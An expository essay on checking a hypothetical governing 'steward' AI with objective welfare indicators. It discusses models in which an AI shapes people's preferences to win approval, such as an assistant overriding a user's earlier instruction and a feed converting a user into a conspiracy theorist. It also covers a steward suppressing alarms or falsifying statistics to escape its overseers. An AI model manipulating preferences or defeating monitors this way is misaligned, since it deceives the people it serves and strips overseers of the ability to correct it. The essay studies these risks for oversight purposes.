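# Objective welfare indicators as a check on an AI that governs and shapes preferences

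## An AI that governs people and also shapes what they want

Objective welfare indicators measure people's condition independently of what those people think of it. Death rates are the clearest example, and others include measured health and material living conditions. Governments have long used such figures to compare regions and judge policies. A newer proposal would use them to check a steward AI, which is an AI system that a society has entrusted to govern on its members' behalf. The proposal responds to the worry that such a system could also change what people want, until they approved of its mistakes.

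Suppose a hypothetical steward AI made a value error, meaning that what it pursued differed from what is in fact good for the people it governed. For example, it might put too much weight on economic output and close village clinics. Ordinarily, the villagers would reveal the error. Those who now had to travel forty miles with a sick child would complain, give the government a low mark in a satisfaction survey and vote to replace it. They could do this without a theory of welfare or access to the steward's code, as long as they minded what had happened to them and had some way of making it known.

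Preference shaping, which means changing what people want or approve of, keeps objections from forming, whereas censorship and ballot fraud stop people from making them known. If the villagers have come to think of medicine as an indulgence, the clinics will stay closed even if the ballot is secret and the count is honest. A value error is self-concealing when its effects include leading people to approve of it. People also lower their wants to fit poor circumstances without any AI (philosophers call the results adaptive preferences), but a steward could produce the same result across a whole population, and might do better on its own training objective by doing so.

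An AI that governs people can change what they want without anyone intending it to. If its training rewards approval, it can earn approval by giving people what they want or by moving their wants towards what it already provides, and a score that counts only approval does not distinguish between the two. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) argues that users' changing tastes are part of the environment that produces clicks, so a recommender system that maximises clicks over time has to model those changes, at least implicitly. The paper defines an incentive to influence people without reference to purpose. An objective creates such an incentive if every optimal policy makes people's evaluations develop differently from how they would have developed had the system done nothing. Even a system rewarded only for acting at random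 would qualify if its random actions changed what people want. The definition needs a baseline of inaction, which Carroll and colleagues admit is hard to ground in practice. It must be harder still for a government, since nobody can say what people would have wanted if no one had governed them.

### Three accounts of welfare

Whether a shaped population has lost anything depends on what welfare is, and philosophers have three main accounts of it.

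According to hedonism, a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. A governing AI might train people to describe dull or painful lives as pleasant, which would make their reports misleading. But it might also make them enjoy lives they would once have found miserable. Their reports would then be true, and a hedonist would have to count the change as a gain, at least while the enjoyment lasts.

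The second account identifies welfare with getting what one wants. Its simplest version is the most vulnerable of the three to a steward that shapes preferences, because it counts fitting people's wants to their circumstances as raising their welfare. The villagers do not misreport anything. Defenders of the account usually appeal instead to the preferences a person would have if she were well informed, or if no one had interfered with her. On that version, changing people's wants does not automatically raise their welfare, but a pollster cannot measure those hypothetical preferences.

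The third account holds that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. This objective list commonly includes health, knowledge and friendship, though people dispute what else belongs on it. A population that has stopped caring about health still benefits from it. But if an official drew up the list by asking people whose wants the AI had shaped, their answers could still mislead the official.

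### Evaluations and the state of the world

Carroll and colleagues provide a model in which we can state the difference between attitudes and conditions exactly. Reinforcement learning usually describes a decision problem by a set of states s, a set of actions a, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) that scores the move from s to s′ under action a. In their model, the reward function varies with θ, the "cognitive state" of the person whose evaluation supplies the reward. This state includes the person's preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else internal that affects the evaluation. The AI's action can change both the world and the person, with probability T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), and the same person can give the same event different scores R_θ(s, a, s′) in different cognitive states.

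The model has no term for an objective indicator, but it is easy to add one as a function I(s) that depends only on the state of the world. If θ changes while s stays fixed, R_θ may go from strongly negative to strongly positive, but I(s) stays the same. Votes, complaints and survey answers all vary with θ, whereas a steward can change I(s) only by changing something in the world.

The line between s and θ is less clear in practice than in the model. Someone has to decide what belongs on each side (chronic pain could go on either), and Carroll and colleagues list that choice among their model's assumptions. People also act on what they want, so a change in θ tends to show up in s eventually. Indicators are useful mostly because θ affects s in this way, as the paper's first example shows.

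Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. But the assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, and it has learned that soothing her worries raises satisfaction more than continually urging her to eat well, so it soothes her. Later she asks for fast food, gets it, and is, the example stipulates, truly satisfied. Her earlier self might have been horrified, and the paper asks whether an assistant that has done this counts as aligned with her. Everything that depends on Alice's attitudes has improved, but her diet and blood pressure are part of s. If the food does her the harm she originally feared, I(s) gets worse while R_θ gets better, and anyone who compared the two would have a reason to look into the assistant.

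In the second example, an AI at each step either shows Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or does nothing, which returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores exposure at −100 and being left alone at 10. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at 100 and being left alone at −100. The AI maximises the sum of the scores, with each step scored by Bob as he is at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this objective real-time reward and think recommender systems that learn from clicks roughly pursue it. Over H steps, constant exposure earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving Bob alone earns 10H.

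| Steps | Expose Bob every time | Leave Bob alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

When the AI plans three or more steps ahead, its best policy is to turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist and keep him one. His initial objection reduces the AI's total reward by 100 once, which is close to nothing over a government's planning horizon.

An indicator would not help Bob in the example as stated. The model has only one world state, so I(s) is the same before and after his conversion. It would change only if his new beliefs led him to do something with physical consequences, such as refusing a vaccine and falling ill. A value error that leaves every listed indicator unchanged is a silent error, and such errors are a serious problem for the whole proposal.

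The paper retells Bob's story with another character, Diana, and her case gives some reason to look at the world anyway. She is tired and scrolling on her couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she does not want beforehand but welcomes once she has energy. Her payoffs are exactly the same as Bob's. Many people will think better of the trainer than of the conspiracy feed, though the trainer may be guilty of paternalism. If they are right, the numbers that Bob and Diana report cannot explain the difference between the two cases. Some of the difference may be visible in the state s, for instance in whether Diana gets fitter.

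### Attempts to choose better preferences

Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of keeping preferences as the standard while choosing whose evaluation counts, and they find a flaw in each. If only a person's final preferences count, the AI is free to convert Bob, because only the converted Bob judges the result. Scoring by initial preferences protects natural Bob, but if he had started out as a conspiracy theorist, it would keep him one, even if he later happened to change his mind. An AI that governed by this rule would hold a society to the opinions it had when the AI took office. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if it is at least as good as inaction when judged from every cognitive state the person could reach. In Bob's and Diana's cases, only inaction passes. They suggest that the model could extend to a whole society, with θ standing for its aggregated preferences, but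 leave that to later work. The cautious rule would presumably be more restrictive there, because a policy would have to pass many more evaluations.

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) rejects preferences as the target of alignment. It criticises four theses that it calls the preferentist approach: that human behaviour approximately maximises the satisfaction of preferences, that rational agency consists in maximising expected utility, that an AI aligned with one person should satisfy her preferences, and that an AI aligned with many people should satisfy their preferences in aggregate. One of its arguments against the last two is that preferences shift with time and context, which makes it unclear what alignment with a person means once her preferences have changed. It proposes instead to hold each AI system to normative standards that suit its social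 role and that everyone with a stake has agreed on.

For a steward AI, those standards might resemble the duties of a public office, and a duty to keep people alive continues even if they stop asking for it. The weak point is that the standards depend on agreement. If the parties negotiate or renegotiate them after the steward has been shaping opinion for some years, it will have influenced the views they bring to the negotiation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would probably object to having such a steward at all, since they want many AI systems under different norms and reject the aim of aligning one powerful system with the preferences of all humanity.

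### Work of 2025 and 2026

More recent work has extended the model and added some evidence from real users. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that an alignment test based on expressed preferences cannot distinguish a system that respects people's agency from one that wins compliance by shaping their wants. Like the 2024 model, theirs separates the world state from the preference state, but it also separates beliefs and the way the system frames and presents options. Separating beliefs matters for a steward because a villager who thinks clinics are useless needs different help from one who knows they work but has stopped caring.

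Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose five constraints on how:

- The system should not set a person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values at lasting odds with one another.
- The person should endorse the course of events when she looks back on it.
- Her preferences should not drift too far or too fast from a baseline.
- Factual errors that feed her preferences should not grow.
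- When the system is unsure what she wants, it should keep her options open.

These differ a good deal in how well they guard against a self-concealing error. The test of looking back is nearly worthless, because the steward has shaped the preferences on which any endorsement would rest. The limit on drift is more promising, but it requires someone to measure a preference state that nobody can observe directly, and the paper doesn't specify how to measure distance, how large the limit should be or which baseline to use. The paper offers a sketch and no experiment. Its ultimate goal is a person's true well-being, which it takes to include objective dimensions of flourishing as well as satisfied preferences, but it names no indicators for the objective dimensions.

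The evidence from users is modest and comes from chatbots. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leaves users with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acting against their own values. The most common severe form, distortion of the user's picture of reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. But in a separate set of conversations on which users had left feedback, those with moderate or severe potential received thumbs-up ratings at a rate above the baseline. This is a small example of users approving of conversations that may disempower them. The result is observational, concerns only the risk of disempowerment, and comes from users who chose to give feedback. Sharma and colleagues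 allow that it could reflect a robust human wish to defer.

They connect their findings to a 2025 argument by Kulveit and colleagues that as AI systems displace people from the economy and from the making of culture, people lose the means of keeping those systems in line with human values. A society could then end up with something like a steward AI without having decided to appoint one. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) calls the corresponding danger to individuals "preference laundering". Over long use, a system's own objectives come to appear as its user's wishes, and the system then appears to serve her by pursuing them. The paper warns of this but does not measure it.

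### Monitors, targets and alarms

An indicator can serve as a monitor or a target for a steward AI. A monitor is a measure that overseers watch for signs of error but do not use as the goal. A target is a measure that the AI is rewarded for improving or penalized for missing. The proposal to check a steward AI with objective indicators uses them as monitors, partly because a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once it becomes a target (Goodhart's law). An alarm is a reading bad enough to call for an inquiry into the AI. It does not show that the AI is at fault, since an epidemic can raise the death rate under a good government too.

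## The argument for objective indicators, premise by premise

The argument for monitoring a steward AI with objective indicators has six premises:

1. Once a steward AI can shape what people want, their approval is weak evidence that it governs them well.
2. Some measures of people's condition do not depend on their approval.
3. Those measures track part of what is good for people.
4. A serious value error would probably move at least one of them.
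5. The readings that reach the overseers are honest.
6. Someone who learns of a bad reading is able and willing to act on it.

If all six premises are true, overseers who watch the indicators have a better chance of catching and correcting a serious value error than overseers who rely on approval alone. If approval remained good evidence whatever the steward did, overseers would hardly need the indicators. If any of the other five premises is false, the indicators do not work, for reasons that depend on the premise.

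### Approval that the steward has produced

Political philosophers have long worried about governments that create their own support. Bernard Williams held that a state owes each of its subjects an acceptable justification of its power. His Critical Theory Principle adds that people's acceptance of the justification does not count if the state's coercive power produced it. *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints* (Aytac, 2022) illustrates the principle with a state that brainwashes people through its own media. Such a state uses its power to justify that same power, which is circular.

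Aytac objects that the principle rules out too much. Some people accept a government because its power over others has become part of their social identity. The principle would discount their acceptance as a by-product of state power, even though nobody has coerced or indoctrinated them. This is a problem for a theory of legitimacy, but much less of one for a premise about evidence. A pollster who wants to know whether a steward AI has governed well has to know whether people would have approved less if it had governed badly. If some harmless side effect of its rule would have kept them loyal either way, their loyalty is not evidence of how well it governed, whether or not it dominated anyone.

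Approval can lose its value as evidence even when no state tries to influence it. The Swedish sociologist Robert Erikson (1988), in *Descriptions of Inequality*, points out that people's satisfaction depends partly on what they think they are due, so a survey of satisfaction largely measures how well they have adapted. People who have lived in poor conditions for years may report more satisfaction than people who are used to a very high standard and have just suffered a small loss. Erikson thought this was unacceptable in a measure of welfare.

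The premise is stronger the more the steward influences people's opinions. If it has just taken office or has little influence over opinion, surveys and elections are probably the better check, because people can complain about things that no statistician has thought to count.

### Measures of people's conditions

Erikson and his colleagues asked people to describe their circumstances instead of rating them. For Sweden's first level-of-living survey, in 1968, interviewers questioned about 6,000 residents aged 15 to 75. The surveys covered nine areas of life, including health, housing, work and education. A typical descriptive question is what temperature people have indoors in winter, whereas a satisfaction question would be how good the heating is. On health, interviewers asked whether people could walk 100 metres briskly, run the same distance and climb stairs without difficulty.

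The answers still came from interviews, and Erikson concedes that such descriptions contain some evaluation. A woman who has come to see breathlessness as normal may say that she climbs stairs without difficulty. A thermometer in her living room or a register of deaths does not depend on her judgment, but covers much less of her life. If every available measure depended on people's attitudes, the overseers would in effect be running a second approval poll.

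A measure can be independent of approval and still have nothing to do with welfare, so the indicators must also track something good. The economist Amartya Sen made the best-known case that death rates do. In *Mortality as an Indicator of Economic Success and Failure* (1998), he argues that they can show how well an economy serves people where national income figures mislead. His reasons are that people value being alive, that they have to be alive to do almost anything else they value, and that death rates tend to go together with other things that matter, such as nutrition and medical care. One of his examples is the Indian state of Kerala, where people lived far longer than its low income would suggest. He has also argued that people's own reports of illness can give a false picture of their health. Sen was writing about human governments and economies, but the link between death rates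 and other conditions would be useful to anyone overseeing a steward AI, since they could not measure every condition separately.

One can accept Sen's reasons without holding an objective list theory of welfare. A hedonist can accept them because illness usually hurts. Someone who thinks welfare consists in getting what one wants can treat a rise in early deaths as evidence that people are losing something they would have wanted if nobody had changed their minds. Scanlon (1975) argues in *Preference and urgency* that we seem to use objective standards anyway when we compare the urgency of different people's claims, and that standards based only on preferences give strongly counterintuitive results. Most of us would put a villager who lacks medicine ahead of one who wants a bigger festival, even if the second villager's desire is stronger. But Scanlon finds the reasons for using objective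 standards inconclusive and possibly circular, so the premise may be more widely accepted than its justification warrants.

For a monitor, that may be enough. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) raises three difficulties for objective list theories: what goes on the list, who should decide, and whether anyone may disregard a person's preferences as misguided. Overseers who use the list only to decide when to open an inquiry can largely avoid the third, because an inquiry doesn't force anyone to live differently. They must still avoid mistaking a change in taste for a harm. Household income may fall, for example, because people have chosen to work less.

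Erikson answered this problem by comparing groups. One unemployed person may prefer leisure, but if unemployment differs systematically between regions, anyone who attributes the difference to preference has to explain why people in one region would dislike work more. This is a good reply for Sweden in 1968, but it is weaker against a steward AI, which might have given the two regions different preferences.

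### From a value error to a correction

The premise that a serious value error would change an indicator is the hardest to test, because no AI has governed a society. The main reason to believe it is that a government with the wrong priorities has to take resources or attention away from something, and many of the things it might neglect affect health. If an AI steward closed village clinics, more children would probably die, even if their parents had stopped minding the closures. But the steward could also keep everyone fed and housed while making them servile, and death rates might not change.

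Overseers could catch more errors by watching more indicators. The Swedish surveys went well beyond health and income to include what Erikson calls political resources, such as voting, union membership and the ability to file a complaint. But each added indicator makes it more likely that at least one will look bad by chance. Suppose that each of nine indicators had a one-in-ten chance of looking bad under a good government, independently of the others. At least one would look bad about 61% of the time (1 − 0.9⁹). In practice the indicators would overlap, which reduces the problem. In Sweden, for instance, poor health tended to go with few social contacts and little leisure activity.

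The overseers couldn't easily avoid the problem by combining everything into one score, either. Erikson argues that no impartial method can decide which of two people is better off if one has worse health and the other less money. He once counted how many of five kinds of problem each person had, but he called the equal weighting "quite problematic" because it hid value judgements. The overseers of a steward AI would therefore have to decide which bad readings, alone or together, amount to an alarm. It would be safer to decide this before the steward has had years to influence them.

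The readings must also be reported honestly. Erikson reports a scheme by Sten Johansson, who designed the 1968 survey, in which political decisions require answers to three questions: what conditions are, what goals to pursue and by what means. People can settle goals by debate, but finding out what conditions are requires measurement, such as counting the unemployed. If the steward ran the statistics office, it would produce the figures by which others judged it. False readings could leave the overseers worse off than having none, since the overseers might relax their other checks.

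Even an accurate warning achieves nothing if no one acts on it. *Measuring Welfare beyond GDP* (Kullenberg and Nelhans, 2017) gives an example from the history of the 1968 survey. Johansson conducted the survey for the Low Income Committee, which the Swedish government had set up in 1965. It revealed surprisingly severe poverty among the lower working classes, which embarrassed the ruling Social Democrats. In a radio debate, the finance minister asked what healthy person would work for less than five kronor an hour, and in 1971 the prime minister, Olof Palme, disbanded the committee. Researchers at the Swedish Institute for Social Research kept the survey going by repeating it in 1974 and 1981, and a sociologist at the institute credited it with giving the debate on welfare a firmer empirical basis. This happened in a democracy with a free press. Overseers might see even less reason to respond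 if a steward AI had shaped their values.

### What good and bad readings show

The six premises support only the weak claim that bad readings show that something is wrong and give overseers a reason to investigate the steward. The strong claim, that good readings show that the steward's values are right, needs the further premise that almost no serious value error could leave the indicators looking good.

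Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, makes the difference clear. Let E mean that the steward has a serious value error and A that the indicators have raised an alarm. Then:

P(E | A) = P(A | E) × P(E) / [P(A | E) × P(E) + P(A | no E) × P(no E)]

The following numbers are illustrative, and nobody knows the real ones. Suppose that, before anyone looks at the indicators, there is a 20% chance that a steward AI has a serious error. The indicators raise an alarm for half of the stewards with a serious error and 10% of those without one. Among 1,000 societies, each with its own steward, 200 would have a serious error, and 100 of those would have an alarm. Of the other 800, 80 would have a false alarm. An alarm therefore raises the chance of a serious error from 20% to 100 in 180, or about 56%. Of the 820 societies without an alarm, 100 would have a serious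 error, so the absence of an alarm lowers the chance to about 12%.

How informative an alarm is depends on how much more often alarms occur with an error than without one. If only a tenth of errors trigger an alarm, the 1,000 societies produce 20 true alarms and 80 false ones. The chance of error is then 20% whether or not there is an alarm, the same as it was at the start.

| Errors that trigger an alarm | False alarms | Chance of error after an alarm | Chance of error after silence |
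|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 56% | 12% |
| 70% | 30% | 37% | 10% |
| 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 0% | 10% | 0% | 22% |

The row with 70% shows what could happen if the overseers lowered the threshold for an alarm. They would catch more errors but learn less from each alarm. The useless case, with 10% in both columns, could result from a poor list or from false readings. A steward that suppressed four out of five true alarms would turn the top row into this case. If it suppressed all of them, only stewards without a serious error would set off an alarm.

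The same arithmetic applies to approval. Suppose 90% of populations approve of their steward, whether or not it has a serious error. Then 180 of the 200 populations with an error approve, as do 720 of the other 800, so the chance of error given approval is still 20%. If self-concealing errors made approval more common, so that 95% of populations with an error approved and only 80% of those without, approval would be weak evidence of error, raising its probability from 20% to about 23%.

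The strong claim requires indicators that catch nearly every error. If the false alarm rate stays at 10%, they would have to catch about 193 of the 200 errors for the absence of an alarm to lower the chance of error to 1%. Waiting longer would help only with errors that eventually show up. If half of all serious errors never do, no number of good years can bring the chance below about 11%, because the 100 societies with those errors will look just like the 800 with no error.

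### Who has argued for a standard of this kind

No published work appears to defend all six premises for an AI that governs a society. Several authors defend parts of the argument, usually for human governments or for an AI that serves one person.

The closest precedent is probably Scandinavian. Johansson objected that regular surveys of satisfaction would act as "continuous pseudo-plebiscites", doing in a dubious way what parties and unions do in a democracy. As Kullenberg and Nelhans report, Erikson and the Finnish sociologist Hannu Uusitalo warned in 1987 that a state guided by happiness might keep people happy without improving their lives. Erikson thought planners should define their goals by people's actual conditions. He associated the "futuristic hells" of literature with states that act directly on people's satisfaction.

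That is very close to the worry about preference shaping, but Erikson's remedy differs from the proposal for a steward AI. He wanted conditions to serve as planning goals, and so as targets rather than monitors. He also gave people's preferences an important role, since citizens would influence those goals through democratic politics. A steward that shaped preferences could interfere with that influence too. The economist Robin Hanson has also proposed a form of government in which betting markets choose policies according to outcome measures fixed in advance.

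The nearest equivalent in writing on AI is Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), which considers six things an AI might be aligned with: instructions, intentions, the preferences people reveal by their behaviour, the preferences they would have if they were informed and rational, their interests, and moral values. An AI aligned with a person's interests would do what is objectively best for her. Gabriel sees much to recommend this option, partly because people disagree less about the core elements of well-being than about what it is rational to want. Such an AI would also not help its user harm herself, and would be less likely to harm others. He concludes that AI should not act against human interests, and offers this as a "rough boundary condition" alongside safety.

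Gabriel has several reservations. Punishing a scapegoat to prevent violence, for example, can be in a society's interest and still be wrong. People's interests also conflict, so an AI would need principles for trading them off that took account of justice and rights. It would need to know whether future people and animals count. An approach based on interests may also miss other values, such as the intrinsic value of the environment. Gabriel prefers an AI that follows moral principles people have chosen by a fair process. For a steward's overseers, these reservations suggest that an AI could improve every measure of average well-being by unjust means.

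Gabriel's discussion also concerns what an AI should pursue, mostly for one person with one AI. It does not cover how anyone would discover that the AI was pursuing something else. He notes that scientists cannot observe interests directly but can gather data on what makes lives go well and on what people believe contributes to their well-being. Only the first kind of data would be much use as an independent check on a steward that shaped preferences.

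More recent work on well-being has, if anything, tied the standard more closely to users' choices. In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that AI should actively support human flourishing as well as avoid harm. They cite research that takes flourishing to include physical and mental health, purpose, character, close relationships and satisfaction with life. But they insist that individuals and communities must decide what a system should aim at, since otherwise it risks becoming paternalistic. They distinguish guidance that users have authorised from goals imposed by others. Requiring users' authorisation protects them from an AI with fixed ideas about the good life, but not from one that has first influenced what they would authorise.

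## When deaths and measured health contradict what people report

People who have lived in bad conditions for a long time often complain less than an outsider would expect. Their cases can help test two of the argument's premises, that some measures of people's condition do not depend on their approval and that a serious value error would probably change at least one of these measures. Much of the best-known evidence comes from India, where states with very different schools and hospitals take part in the same national health surveys.

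### Adaptive preferences

The philosopher Jon Elster made adaptive preferences a standard topic with *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable behind the title, a fox that cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster thought that preferences that adapt in this way are a poor guide to how well off someone is, since the fox would have wanted the grapes if it could have reached them. He meant changes that people do not notice in themselves, and he did not object to a man deliberately training himself to enjoy what he can afford. He also distinguished adaptation from manipulation. An oppressed group may resign itself to its position, and its rulers may benefit, without the rulers having caused the resignation.

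Sen was more concerned with lasting poverty. He argued in the 1980s that people with no prospect of a better life may learn to take pleasure in very little and to want only what seems attainable. A measure of satisfied desires would then make their deprivation look milder than it is. Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, concluded that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. Her list of central human capabilities includes things that many women have not wanted. She tries to limit the paternalism of such a list by asking governments to make people able to do these things while leaving them free to choose whether to do them.

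One of Nussbaum's examples is Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed for years in an abusive marriage. According to Nussbaum, Vasanti seems to have thought the abuse was painful and bad, but something women had to put up with. She later left her husband and helped other battered women report their cases to the police. She had never liked being beaten, but her idea of what she could object to had adapted, so she might have honestly told an interviewer that she was in pain without making any complaint.

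Adaptation of this kind differs from preference shaping by a steward AI. People usually lower their wants after the clinic has closed, or because there never was one, and many keep complaining. A steward could start before the closure, choose which wants to change, and return to the villagers who had not yet come round. Hardship is also uneven, so researchers can compare one region with another. If a steward had shaped everyone alike, overseers would have no unshaped region for comparison, though they could still compare death rates with those of earlier years. The Indian cases can therefore show that people's reports differ from their actual condition, but they probably understate how large a gap an agent could create.

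### Long lives and frequent illness in Kerala

In *Health*, a short editorial in the *British Medical Journal*, Sen (2002) distinguished "internal" views of health, based on patients' own perceptions, from "external" views, based on what doctors or pathologists observe. His main example compared two Indian states. Kerala had the country's highest literacy and longest lives, but also by far its highest rate of reported illness. Bihar had short lives and very poor schools and medical services, but its people reported among the least illness.

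*Morbidity in India since 1944* (Srinivasan, Muraleedharan and Pratap, 2017) quotes Sen's explanation. He argued that people with schooling and access to doctors are better at recognising their own illnesses, while people without them may take a treatable condition for a natural state. He added that Americans report even higher rates of the same diseases than people in Kerala do.

The Government of India's *Selected Indicators of Human Development for Major States* lists life expectancy at birth in 1993–97 as 73.3 years in Kerala and 59.6 in Bihar. Infant mortality was 14 per thousand in Kerala and 66 in Bihar. Life expectancy was even lower in Assam, at 56.7 years, and Madhya Pradesh, at 55.5.

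Later surveys show the same contrast in reported illness. *Morbidity transition at the national and sub-national level and their determinants* (Bramhankar and Dhar, 2024) uses four rounds of India's National Sample Survey to calculate how many people per thousand had been ill in the previous fifteen days. Down To Earth's *Rapidly greying Kerala and Bengal have the highest number of sick people* gives the equivalent percentages for the 2025 round.

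| Survey | Kerala | Bihar | All India |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 112 | 38 | 56 |
| 2004 | 266 | 54 | 95 |
| 2014 | 370 | 59 | 106 |
| 2018 | 294 | 25 | 79 |
| 2025 | 397 | 99 | 131 |

People in Kerala reported about three times as much illness as people in Bihar in 1995 and nearly twelve times as much in 2018. The Bihar figures up to 2018 add together separate rates for four kinds of illness. By 2025 Bihar no longer reported the least illness, since Chhattisgarh reported less, at 88 per thousand. Bihar's figure had quadrupled in about seven years. A change in what people noticed or in how interviewers asked seems the more likely explanation, since it is hard to believe that four times as many people were ill.

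Mortality in Bihar has also changed. Mukherjee's *Health and Curative Health Care in Bihar* (2024) ranks the state eighth among major Indian states for men's life expectancy and sixteenth for women's. Sen's description no longer fits Bihar's men, though it still fits its women fairly well.

### Whether Kerala is simply sicker

Sen's inference has a gap, because a death rate does not measure illness. Treatment that keeps diabetics alive longer lowers the death rate but increases the number of sick people. For a chronic disease in a stable population, the number of people who have it at any time is roughly the number of new cases each year multiplied by the average number of years patients live with it. If 10 people in every thousand develop the disease each year and survive for five years, about 50 per thousand will have it. If better treatment lets them survive for ten years, about 100 per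 thousand will have it, although nobody's risk of developing it has changed. Keralites could therefore live longest and still be accurate when they report the most illness. In 2018, non-communicable diseases such as diabetes and heart disease made up 177 of the 294 reports per thousand.

Kerala also has one of the oldest populations in India, which accounts for some of the gap. It cannot account for all of it, because the gap appears within age groups too. The South First's *Kerala's healthcare paradox* (2026) gives these figures from the 2025 survey for the share of people who reported an illness:

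| Age | Kerala | All India |
|---|---|---|
| 15–29 | 17% | 4.5% |
| 30–44 | 24.6% | 8.4% |
| 60 and over | 77.8% | 43.9% |

The relative gap is widest among the young, who have had the least time to develop chronic disease. This suggests Keralites notice or mention more of their ailments, though Down To Earth also cites changes in diet and living standards as causes of real disease in the state.

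Bihar is the better evidence for Sen. Only 2.8 people per thousand there reported a non-communicable disease in 2018, while Kerala's rate was about 63 times as high. Many people in Bihar must have had high blood pressure, diabetes or heart disease without reporting it. Bihar's people are younger on average, and untreated patients die sooner, which reduces the number living with a disease at any one time, but neither fact comes close to explaining so large a difference.

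The survey's definition of illness makes such omissions easier. Srinivasan and colleagues explain that in the 1950s, interviewers counted people as ill if they had spent at least a day in bed or could not carry on their normal activities. Later rounds counted anyone who felt unwell, which interviewers cannot check the way they can check whether someone is in bed.

### Schooling, wealth and region

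Indians with less schooling report more illness, which is evidence against the idea that deprived people fail to notice their illnesses. Subramanian, Subramanyam and colleagues (2009) tested this idea with national surveys from 1995–96, 1998–99 and 2004 in *Are self-reports of health and morbidities in developing countries misleading?* The odds of reporting any of the illnesses in the survey were 1.49 times as high for people with no education as for those with the most (95% confidence interval 1.42 to 1.56). People with no education were also about 2.5 times as likely to report sickness in the previous fifteen days. A doctor would expect this pattern, since poorer people generally have worse health. Subramanian and colleagues concluded that researchers should be less dismissive of self-reports, and Srinivasan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using the 2014 survey.

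In Bramhankar and Dhar's figures for India in 2018, reported illness rises with wealth, from 52 per thousand in the poorest fifth of households to 126 in the richest, but falls with education, from 107 among the illiterate to 70 among graduates. These are simple averages, not adjusted for age, and illiterate Indians are older on average. *Do people with different sociodemographic backgrounds value their health differently?* treats the wealth pattern as contradicting life expectancy and death rates, which show that the poor are worse off. The richest households can also afford more visits to doctors, who diagnose their illnesses.

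The finding about education weakens Sen's claim less than it seems to, because Sen was comparing states and Subramanian and colleagues were comparing individuals. Suppose that in a state with good clinics, 30% of educated people and 40% of uneducated people report an illness, and that in a state with bad clinics the figures are 5% and 8%. Less educated people report more illness in both states, but the state with bad clinics still reports far less illness overall, so a minister who relied on these reports would send doctors to the wrong state.

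A study of older people gives some support to this reading. Chen and Mahal (2010), in *Measuring the health of the Indian elderly*, used the 1995–96 survey, which covered about 34,000 people aged 60 and over. They asked whether people in the same condition rate their health by the same standard. Their model treats a person's true health, H*, as something nobody can observe directly:

H* = g(H°, α) + θD + ε

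H° stands for indicators such as hospital stays, chronic diseases and physical impairments, and α for the weight each carries. D marks which of two groups the person belongs to, θ is any real difference in health between the groups, and ε covers everything else. People choose an answer on the survey's scale according to which cut-points (τ₁, τ₂ and so on) H* falls between. Someone with a demanding standard needs a higher H* before she calls her health good.

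Chen and Mahal fitted the model twice for each pair of groups, once with separate cut-points and weights for each group and once with the same ones for both. If the shared version fits much worse, the two groups are rating the same conditions differently. They found that region made a significant difference to how women rated their health, but that sex and education made little difference within regions. These results are roughly what we would expect if Sen was right about places and Subramanian and colleagues were right about individuals. However, Chen and Mahal used broad regions, grouping Bihar with West Bengal, where people report a great deal of illness.

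If everyone in one group lowered all their cut-points by the same amount, Chen and Mahal's model would count the change as part of θ, a real improvement in health. They acknowledge that they cannot test for such a shift. This limitation matters more for a steward AI than it did for them. If a steward made everyone in a population somewhat easier to satisfy, all to the same degree, a statistician using the method would conclude that people had become healthier.

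### Blood pressure readings from the same people

A more direct test is to ask people whether they have a disease and then examine them for it. Onur and Velamuri (2018), in *The gap between self-reported and objective measures of disease status in India*, did this with data on 1,149 people aged 45 to 85 from a 2010 pilot survey in Kerala, Karnataka, Punjab and Rajasthan. Interviewers asked people whether a health professional had ever told them they had high blood pressure, then took three readings. Onur and Velamuri classed people as having high blood pressure if their average was above 140 systolic or 90 diastolic.

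By that standard, 43% had it, but only 17% reported it. Of those with high readings, 77% said nobody had ever told them. The states differed strikingly.

| State | High reading | Reported a diagnosis | High reading but no reported diagnosis, as a share of all high readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punjab | 54% | 20% | 75% |
| Rajasthan | 47% | 3% | 94% |
| Karnataka | 41% | 16% | 74% |
| Kerala | 33% | 33% | 57% |

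Self-reports ranked Kerala worst among the states and Rajasthan best, but blood pressure readings ranked Kerala best and Rajasthan second worst. This is the same contrast Sen drew, but with blood pressure readings instead of death records, it avoids the objection that Kerala may report more illness because sick people live longer there.

Kerala's matching totals of 33% are something of a coincidence. More than half of the Keralites with high readings reported no diagnosis, while 28% of those with normal readings did report one, and the two discrepancies cancelled out. Onur and Velamuri count the second group as false positives, but some of them may have reported a correct diagnosis and had normal readings because their tablets worked.

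The gap was even wider for lung disease, where 4% reported a diagnosis and 43% failed a breathing test. But only 577 people had valid results, and Onur and Velamuri advise caution. They also used a single cut-off for all ages, which may class some healthy older people as ill.

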